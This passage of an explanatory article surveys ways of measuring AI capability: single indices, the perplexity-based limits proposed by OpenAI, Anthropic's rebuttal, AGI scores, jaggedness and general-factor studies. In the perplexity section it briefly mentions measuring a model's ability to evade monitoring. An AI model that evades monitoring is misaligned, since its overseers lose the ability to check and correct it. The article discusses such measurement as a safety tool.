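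Breakdowns have drawbacks, according to the article. Someone has to label the questions, and smaller groups give noisier results. If a model gets 75% on 200 questions, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. For a group of 20 of those questions, it is nearly 10 points, so some apparent weaknesses will be due to chance.

The two proposals with Burnell as first author are in tension over how much to disclose about test questions. The 2023 article recommends publishing information about every question, including its labels, so that other researchers can look for patterns the evaluators missed. The 2026 framework calls for keeping the questions private. Evaluators could still publish whether a model passed or failed each question, but outsiders who had not seen the questions would learn little from that. They would have to rely on the independent auditor that the framework recommends.

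### Trends, forecasts and cost

A single number is most useful for tracking whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. Epoch AI separately estimated that progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024. METR's time horizon, a single benchmark, also showed an acceleration, of 40% in October 2024.

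The trend also gives a rough forecast. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with an ECI of 162.5. At 14 points a year, the record would have reached about 168 five months later, but Fable 5.2 scored 174. That is roughly five months ahead of the trend, although the scores are uncertain and the true lead could be larger or smaller. Epoch AI also combines the index with data on computing power to estimate how much of the improvement comes from better software.

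A trend in one number can still hide differences between the companies behind it. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist broke the ECI record down by company in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread from 2024. The 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. On this reading, the two accelerations in the record came from two companies that each sped up once and then set the record for a time, not from the industry as a whole.

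Google DeepMind has used a single number for the same purpose. In October 2026, seven months after publishing the cognitive framework, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). An internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI was by then writing most of the company's production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. Ten separate results could settle whether progress had sped up only if they all moved in the same way. If reasoning began improving faster while memory improved more slowly, someone would have to decide how much weight to give each.

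Single scores are also quick to update. A new model can enter ECI with four usable benchmark results, some of which its developer may already have published. The Intelligence Index requires about 6,250 attempts at tasks but no human participants. The drawback is that developers can report only flattering results or train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI tries to limit selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It concedes that training for particular benchmarks can inflate a model's score.

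### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using a different kind of single score, perplexity, to limit how capable AI may become. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen, rather than how well it answers questions. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

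Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If those losses are natural logarithms per token, the geometric average of the probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI measures the loss on its internal code, which it keeps out of the training data.

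Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the first proposal on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most modern AI methods use the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wants developers to agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them.

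OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a post in which they called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, but did not say where the first threshold should be or who would check compliance.

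Some evidence suggests that perplexity captures something general. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2023) studied models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It found that models at the same perplexity were learning to predict similar tokens, whatever their size. Perplexity also predicted a model's behavior better than the model's size or the computing power used to train it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called perplexity a good candidate for one tracking measure among several.

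But those were pretrained models, and developers now give models a great deal of further training. On 4 December, Anthropic replied to Pachocki's essay with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool. His main objection is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results and teach it, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems.

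oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures from his reply, which compare OpenAI's loss with an index that Anthropic uses internally. The last column adds Epoch's public scores, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
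| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are about 14 points apart on ECI, which is a year's progress at the recent rate. A limit set at a loss of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index.

The evidence comes from a party to the dispute, and Anthropic's index is itself a single score. The online reference page *Epoch AI* describes it as a modified version of ECI that relies mostly on private benchmarks, so its values are not directly comparable with the public ones. But these four models rank in the same order on the public index, with similar gaps. That makes a strong case against a limit that uses pretraining loss alone, and a weaker one against Pachocki, who also asked for "other measurements".

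According to oaoage, Kaplan also objects that developers could shift their loss by changing the training data or the test format, and that a limit on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. No one can compare OpenAI's loss directly with Anthropic's, because each company measures it on its own code. Only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. A common test set would make the losses comparable, but it would not address the missing stage of training.

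Kaplan prefers to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Rupture Brief reports that he also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Measuring evasion separately matters because a model could get much better at it while its overall score barely changed.

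## Turning a profile back into one number

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) came out five months before the DeepMind paper. It also divides cognition into ten parts, but it adds the ten results into a single AGI score. It defines AGI as having the range and skill of a well-educated adult, which corresponds to a score of 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

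Anyone could also combine the results in a DeepMind profile into one number. The methods differ mainly in how much a high score in one faculty can offset a low score in another.

### Ten domains, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues took their domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which shapes most major intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test results tend to rise and fall together. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and drew their ten domains from the rest.

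Each domain is worth 10 points. The last column shows roughly where DeepMind's taxonomy puts the same abilities.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Nearest DeepMind faculty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | memory |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | perception, generation |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | problem solving |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | reasoning |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | executive functions |
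| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | learning, memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | memory |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | perception, generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | perception, generation |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | none |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

The points are further divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (working out a rule from examples), 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what others believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 lost 2 of the 4 points for induction and the 1 point for adapting to unstated rules.

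Both lists have ten entries, but they cover different abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues' list has no separate domain for metacognition, attention or social cognition. Theory of mind is worth 2 points out of 100, though a few other social skills count under knowledge and vision. Speed is worth 10 points, whereas DeepMind leaves it out of its taxonomy. A system that was very bad at understanding people could therefore lose few points from its AGI score but still show a clear weakness in its DeepMind profile.

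Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with humans differently. They specify tasks that a well-educated adult should be able to do, and graders judge whether the AI can do them. They don't give the tasks to a sample of people, so GPT-5's 57% does not mean that it outperforms 57% of adults. They also accept that graders may arrive at different scores. A domain can earn at most 10 points, and GPT-5 already had all 10 in mathematics, so no later model can score higher there.

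The authors chose equal weights to reward breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits them with using domains that psychologists had already established, because a developer can't drop the inconvenient ones after seeing the results. But the theory behind those domains doesn't specify how to weight them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory for a different score and gives half the total weight to sensing and movement. On that score, a system with full marks in every cognitive domain and none for sensing and movement would get 50%.

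There seem to be no published AGI scores for 2026 models. In August 2026, the official page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro was more than 8 points above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, so GPT-5's AGI score of 57% is weak evidence about current systems.

### When strengths make up for weaknesses

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total can mislead. A system could score 90% overall with a zero for long-term memory storage, and it would forget everything between sessions. They recommend publishing the ten results along with the total. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) makes the same complaint, noting that a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage still earns 9 points toward AGI.

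The problem shrinks as the total approaches 100. With ten domains capped at 10 points each, a system that scores 95 must have at least 5 in every domain, while one that scores 90 or less can have a zero. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. Such a model would need more than 5 points in memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. Khoja and Hiscott think progress on memory storage will take a breakthrough, while ordinary research and engineering should close the other gaps.

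Mathematicians have a family of averages, called generalized means, that can be made more or less forgiving of weak results. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how far high scores can make up for low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

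Here are the results for three invented profiles with ten scores each:

| Summary | p | Nine 90s and a 0 | Nine 90s and a 10 | Ten 81s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 1 | 81 | 82 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 72 | 81 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0 | 50 | 81 |
| Minimum | minus infinity | 0 | 10 | 81 |

The average is 81 for both the nine 90s and a 0 and the ten 81s. The geometric mean differs between them, but it is very sensitive to the weakest score. Raising that score from 0 to 10 raises the geometric mean from 0 to 72. The weakest faculty therefore needs a very reliable measurement, since a few lucky answers could change the result completely.

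How heavily a single score should penalize a weakness depends on whether other strengths can make up for it, and to some extent they can. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers use long context windows, which hold the text a model is working with, to compensate for missing long-term memory. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. So for a system without long-term memory, a geometric mean of 0 would be too harsh if the work takes an afternoon, but the average would be too generous for a project lasting months.

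A DeepMind profile can be in percentiles or z-scores, and the choice also affects the single score. The invented system from earlier had a z-score of 2.5 for problem solving and −1 for metacognition, which put it at about the 99th and 16th percentiles. The z-scores average 0.75, which corresponds to the 77th percentile on a bell curve, but the percentiles average only 58. The geometric mean doesn't work with z-scores, because they are negative for anything below the human average.

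### Fourati's coherence measure

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) calculates the generalized mean for every value of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. A system gets a high score only if it does well under both forgiving and strict averaging. Fourati applied this method to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, using 58 as GPT-5's average, one point above their current total.

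| Model | Average | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 scored 0 on memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0. Fourati gets 16 because he replaces zeros with a tiny constant to keep the calculation from breaking down. The 16 matches a constant of one millionth on a scale from 0 to 1, and one billionth would have given 8. His final score depends much less on the constant. With a true zero, GPT-5 would get about 22 instead of 24.

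A single zero still lowers the score sharply. A system that scored 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth would average 90 but score about 38 on Fourati's measure. He also tried raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30 and leaving the others unchanged, which adds only 3 points to the average but lifts the geometric mean to about 55.

Fourati defends the stricter treatment with research on how people's abilities depend on one another. For example, working memory and processing speed can limit how well someone reasons. That is a reason to suspect similar bottlenecks in AI systems, but he doesn't test whether the same weaknesses limit them.

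He also argues that his scores agree better with difficult benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 got about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect the percentage of puzzles a model solves to match its percentage of human ability. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, Google's Gemini Deep Think later got 84.6% on the same test, which by the same reasoning would put it most of the way to AGI.

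The measure can be applied to any set of scores, and Fourati also used it on 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67, ahead of three other models. Using strict means on raw percentages can be misleading, because a small difference between very low scores can change the result a lot. GPT-5.1 had a slightly higher average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5), but its harmonic mean works out at 11 against Claude's 17. Part of the gap comes from MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, where GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. If GPT-5.1 had also scored 1.6%, its harmonic mean would have been 14.

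Most adults would presumably do badly on those problems too, so a score of 1% isn't necessarily weak by human standards. DeepMind proposes converting each result to a human percentile first, which would prevent a low score on a very hard test from being mistaken for a very weak faculty.

### The jaggedness index

People in AI often call the uneven abilities of current models "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to measure this unevenness. All nine authors, including Burnell, were at Google DeepMind. They count a model as jagged only where its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern, so they start with z-scores.

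They first limit each z-score to between −3 and 3, so that one vastly superhuman result can't dominate. They then take the standard deviation of the limited z-scores:

J = √( ((z₁ − m)² + … + (z_N − m)²) / N )

Here m is the average of the N z-scores. If a model has the same z-score on every task, J is 0, however far above or below people the model is. The highest possible value of J is 3, which occurs when half the z-scores are at each limit.

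Morris and colleagues worked through an example with two Google models and two benchmarks. The benchmarks were AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 problems, and ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
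| Mathematics z-score | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning z-score | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap is 3.01, so its index is 1.50. The newer model improved on both tests, so its average rose, and its jaggedness fell because it improved much more on visual reasoning.

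This example is meant to illustrate the method, not to endorse the two benchmarks. Two tasks are far too few to describe how uneven a model is overall, and these two test practical skills rather than cognitive faculties. The visual weakness is also out of date. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1. That would be a z-score of 1.15.

A bigger problem is that the human averages come from different groups. Morris and colleagues treat the people who took the mathematics test as experts, but they compare the models' visual reasoning with that of a general sample. If the mathematics scores were also compared with those of ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. Their indices would then be 2.01 and 1.26. The newer model would still be smoother, but both would look much more jagged.

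The tests' maximum scores distort the index too. Full marks would give a z-score of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 in visual reasoning. A model with full marks on both tests would therefore have a jaggedness of 0.47, even though it had shown no weakness on either.

Random error also makes profiles look more uneven than they are. Suppose a model's true z-score is 1 on all ten faculties, but each measurement is typically off by 0.3. The index would be nearly 0.3 instead of 0. DeepMind's index doesn't correct for this, but *GENSTRAT* (2026), which studies how language models play strategic games, subtracts the estimated error and gives a 95% interval for each model's jaggedness. Some uncertainty remains after the correction. When the researchers randomly split the data for nine models in half, the jaggedness rankings from the two halves were only moderately similar, with a correlation of 0.57.

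### Why the floor sets the level

Morris and colleagues measure how close a system is to AGI by its floor, which is its level on its weakest ability, rather than by the jaggedness index or an average. They chose the floor because "general" implies competence across all abilities, and a system can be at the human level on average and still lack that generality. They also expect a very low floor to limit what a system can do in practice, since even a brilliant mathematical reasoner probably needs some minimum of memory and planning to have much impact.

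The March 2026 framework implicitly follows the same logic. Burnell and colleagues don't add up results across the ten faculties, but their three example patterns sort systems by their lowest result. The patterns are below the median in at least one faculty, above the median in all ten, and at the 99th percentile in all ten.

Accounts of DeepMind's earlier *Levels of AGI* differ on how many tasks a system must do well to reach a level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the levels as minimum performance across tasks, while *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) says a system must reach the threshold on "most tasks". A system at the 95th percentile on nine faculties and the 10th on the remaining one would meet the 90th-percentile threshold for "Expert" on most faculties. Under a strict minimum, however, it would fall short even of "Competent", which requires the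 50th.

The average, the floor and the spread (the jaggedness index) each leave out something that another of them shows. These invented systems have ten z-scores each:

| System | Average | Floor | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five faculties at 2, five at −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Five at 3, five at −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Five at 2, five at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nine at 2, one at −1 | 1.7 | −1 | 0.9 |
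| All ten at −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Developers who improve the strong half of the first system get the second, and those who improve its weak half get the third. The average rises by the same amount either way, and only the floor and the spread show which half improved. The floor is the same for a system with one weakness as for a system that is below average at everything. The system with the lowest spread is the worst of the five, so a fall in jaggedness is an improvement only if the average or the floor has not fallen with it. A reader can't tell from any of the three numbers which faculty is weak.

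The floor is also vulnerable to measurement error because it is the lowest measured result. If a system is exactly average on all ten faculties and each z-score is typically off by 0.3, its lowest result will be about −0.46. Testing more faculties would lower that figure further, even though the system would be no worse.

Morris and colleagues don't think the floor is enough for forecasting. A system with a low floor and very high peaks could transform parts of society long before it counted as AGI, which would surprise anyone watching only the floor. They still think a rising floor is itself a warning sign, since complex harmful plans require several abilities at once. But they say researchers still need to test how jaggedness relates to real risks.

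Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, goes further and calls worst-case performance a lagging indicator. If a system is very uneven, its average and best abilities will be far beyond human level by the time its weakest ability reaches that level. He thinks the worst case matters most where a single failure could be catastrophic, and the best case matters most where one success is enough, as with finding a mathematical proof that is easy to check.

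Coey also offers a simple model of work in which output is the product of how well each task is done. If a job has ten tasks and a person has an 80% chance of getting each one right, the chance that the whole job succeeds is 0.8 to the tenth power, or 11%. An AI system that succeeds 95% of the time on nine tasks but always fails the tenth has no chance of finishing alone, which matches its geometric mean of zero. But if the person takes over the tenth task, the chance rises to 50%. The system's lowest score is still zero, but its help makes the job more than four times as likely to succeed. Coey expects smaller gains in jobs that are hard to divide this way.

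## Whether one general ability explains all the scores

Measuring ten faculties is worth the extra work only if a model's results can differ from one faculty to another. If models that do well on one test do well on nearly all of them, one score gives most of the information and the other nine add little.

Existing benchmark scores support this objection. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test does.

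People show a weaker version of the same pattern. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To explain this, he proposed a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

### How researchers count abilities

Principal component analysis starts with a table of many models' scores on many tests. It converts each score to a z-score, using the models' average and standard deviation on that test instead of people's. The first component is the weighted sum of these z-scores that captures the most variation among the models. The second component captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

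If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If every pair of 12 tests has a correlation of 0.79, the first principal component explains 81% of the variance in the scores. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of reporting high correlations, and doesn't by itself show what causes them.

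Factor analysis is similar, but it separates the variation a test shares with other tests from the variation unique to that test, including random error. It then explains only the shared part.

Researchers have to decide how many components or factors to keep. The Kaiser rule keeps any component that captures more variation than a single test does. Parallel analysis is usually stricter. It keeps a component only if it captures more variation than a component from random data would.

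### One factor, three or eight

The DeepMind framework's lead author had already studied this question with other colleagues in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023). They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modeling (predicting text) and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modeling (−0.50), which is hard to explain with one general ability. But the study had only 29 models, and the three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 0.95 is a common threshold. Three of the main language-modeling tasks also used the same measure of how well a model predicts text, so the language-modeling factor may partly reflect that measure.

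Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample and found a dominant general factor. It accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in studies of people. They had expected four narrower factors beneath it but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

Their choice of tests made this result more likely. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, and three knowledge tests among those nine correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. None of the 12 tested spatial ability. The authors accept that this narrow range may have inflated the general factor. AI tests also tend to be longer than tests for people, which reduces random error and raises correlations. Among six short tests, the average correlation was 0.63, lower than the 0.73 for all 12 but still above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical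 for people.

A few dimensions can be enough for useful predictions. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that one component captured nearly 80% of the variation in scores and three captured about 97%. They accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models' results, but they used several components to do so and found that programming ability was particularly important.

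Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component captured about half of the variation. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. According to the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities, though it predicts benchmark scores well.

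Most of the newest studies also find one dominant dimension, including *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026). In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variation, but parallel analysis allows up to three. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors, and *Messier* (2026), a study of AI agents, found a much weaker first component than the other studies did.

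| Study | Models | Tests | Largest dimension | Number of dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% | 3 for about 97% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | not compared here | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 1 |
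| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | 1 |
| *Messier*, groups of tests | 55 | 5 groups | 55% | 3 for 80% |
| *Messier*, single tests | 162 to 169 | 9 to 28 | 25 to 34% | 4 to 8 for 80% |

The percentages come from different methods, so small differences between them mean little. The number of dimensions also depends on the rule used to count them. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule and also required the factors to explain 85% of the variation. The Kaiser rule is lenient with so many tests and so few models. If 60 models had purely random scores on 44 tests, more than a dozen components would still pass.

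The low figures in *Messier* are the best evidence against one dominant dimension, because its tests cover several kinds of agent work, from programming to operating graphical interfaces. But many results were missing. A model needed results on only two benchmarks to be included in the analysis of single tests, so the 25 to 34% figures are less reliable than the figures from complete tables.

Zhu also tested how much information is lost by using a single score. He left out one benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from the other 11. For four benchmarks based on paid work or agentic tasks, the models' average on the other tests explained 77% of the variation in scores, and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement was larger than chance would explain, but it appeared only with the linear prediction methods, which were also the most accurate.

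### Why the scores rise together

In its analysis of Claude, Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes Claude's distinctive pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

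Model size is another possible cause. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflects size. Zhu reports that when Kearns adjusted scores for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about the level found among people. But in Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with general ability, so a straight-line relationship with size would account for only about 29% of the differences in that ability.

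A wide range of release dates also raises the correlations between tests. If a sample includes both GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, the newer model will score higher on almost any test. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the largest factor's share of the common variation fell from 75% to 60%, though the uncertainty was wide enough to include no fall at all. Because newer models are in fact more capable, adjusting for dates removes real progress along with any misleading trend.

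The general dimension therefore partly measures how new and large a model is. It is useful for comparing models released years apart, but less useful for choosing between two large models released in the same month.

If the contingent explanation is right, the correlations could weaken as developers specialize. Krakauer reports some signs of this. The first component explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. But the last group had only four models, and when he analyzed all the models together on the same four benchmarks, the first component explained 93%.

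A general factor can also arise without a single general ability. According to a theory of human intelligence called process overlap, test scores correlate because different tests draw on some of the same mental processes. A mathematics test and a reading test might both require working memory, so a person with poor working memory would do worse on both. Burnell and colleagues cite this theory when they say that the faculties in the DeepMind framework "interact, overlap, work together, and build on one another". Correlated results would therefore be consistent with their list of ten faculties, but would make it less useful to measure all ten in every model.

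### Variation among models and distance from people

Even if one general factor explained all the differences between models' scores, a model's cognitive profile could still be uneven, because the profile shows how far the model is from people in each ability, not how it differs from other models.

Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on problem solving and 10, 20 and 30 on metacognition. People average 50 on both tests, with a standard deviation of 10.

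| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem-solving score | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Metacognition score | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Problem solving, relative to the models | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Metacognition, relative to the models | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Problem solving, relative to people | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Metacognition, relative to people | −4 | −3 | −2 |

The last four rows are in standard deviations. Each model has the same standing relative to the other models on both tests, so the correlation is perfect and one component explains all of the variation. But Model C is 3 standard deviations above the human average on problem solving and 2 below it on metacognition. If people's scores follow a bell curve, it would outperform nearly everyone on the first and only about 2% of people on the second.

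The difference arises because principal component analysis first subtracts the models' own averages, 60 and 20, which removes the information that all three models are much worse at metacognition. A profile subtracts the human average instead.

For the same reason, a strong general factor isn't evidence that models are close to AGI. Ilić and Gignac point out that a general factor appears in people at all levels of ability. A group of very weak models could also have one, as long as the better models were better at everything.

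Defenders of a single score can reasonably answer that evaluators don't need to measure every faculty in this example. In these three models, the metacognition score is always half the problem-solving score minus 10. If a fourth model scored 90 on problem solving, evaluators could predict a metacognition score of 35, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the human average. They would need to test people on both faculties once, but they could then work out each new model's whole profile from one score, even though the profile would be uneven.

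How well this works depends on how closely real scores follow the general factor. In Zhu's tests on the four work benchmarks, predictions from the average of the other benchmarks were typically off by about half the standard deviation of the models' scores. In the invented example, that would be about 5 points. The fourth model's metacognition score could easily be 30 or 40 instead of 35, which would put it at about the 2nd or the 16th percentile. The prediction would correctly show that the model was weak at metacognition but give only a rough idea of how weak.

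The prediction also assumes that the relationship seen in older models holds for new ones. If a developer made a model much better at metacognition without improving its problem solving, only a test of metacognition would show the change.

AI models differ from people in ways that a general factor doesn't show. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single dominant factor in 156 models' benchmark scores. They also gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. In one, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes already found empty. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their past moves, so remembering was their main difficulty. The models could always see their past moves, but several still scored near zero on the hardest version with images.

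People solved 81% of the pattern puzzles presented as pictures but only about 44% of those presented as text, while the models generally did better with text. Across the tests, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse under the same conditions as people. The other eight models' results had a near-zero or negative correlation with the human pattern. The human samples were tiny, with nine people for the text puzzles and 11 for the box search, so the results are better evidence that the patterns differ than of exactly where any model ranks among people.

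### Abilities that the tests may have missed

Factor analysis can find a separate ability only if the tests measure it and the models differ on it. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) argues mathematically that a set of benchmarks reveals only a minimum number of dimensions, because there may be others that it doesn't test or on which the models hardly vary. If all three models in the example had scored 20 on metacognition, the test would have contributed nothing to any factor, general or otherwise, even though every model was far below the human average.

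This limits what the existing studies can show about DeepMind's list, especially about metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, which have few good tests. Zhu's 12 benchmarks cover professional and agentic work, academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. They would be unlikely to reveal social cognition as a separate ability even if it were completely separate. Maimon and colleagues used a broader set of 44 tasks and found eight factors. One was social and ethical judgment, but only a few tasks defined it.

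The *ADELE technical blog*, which develops a method for rating what test questions demand, traces the conflicting results partly to this problem. It argues that factor analysis needs tests that cover most of the relevant aspects of intelligence. Psychologists took decades to develop such a set for people, and AI may need a different one.

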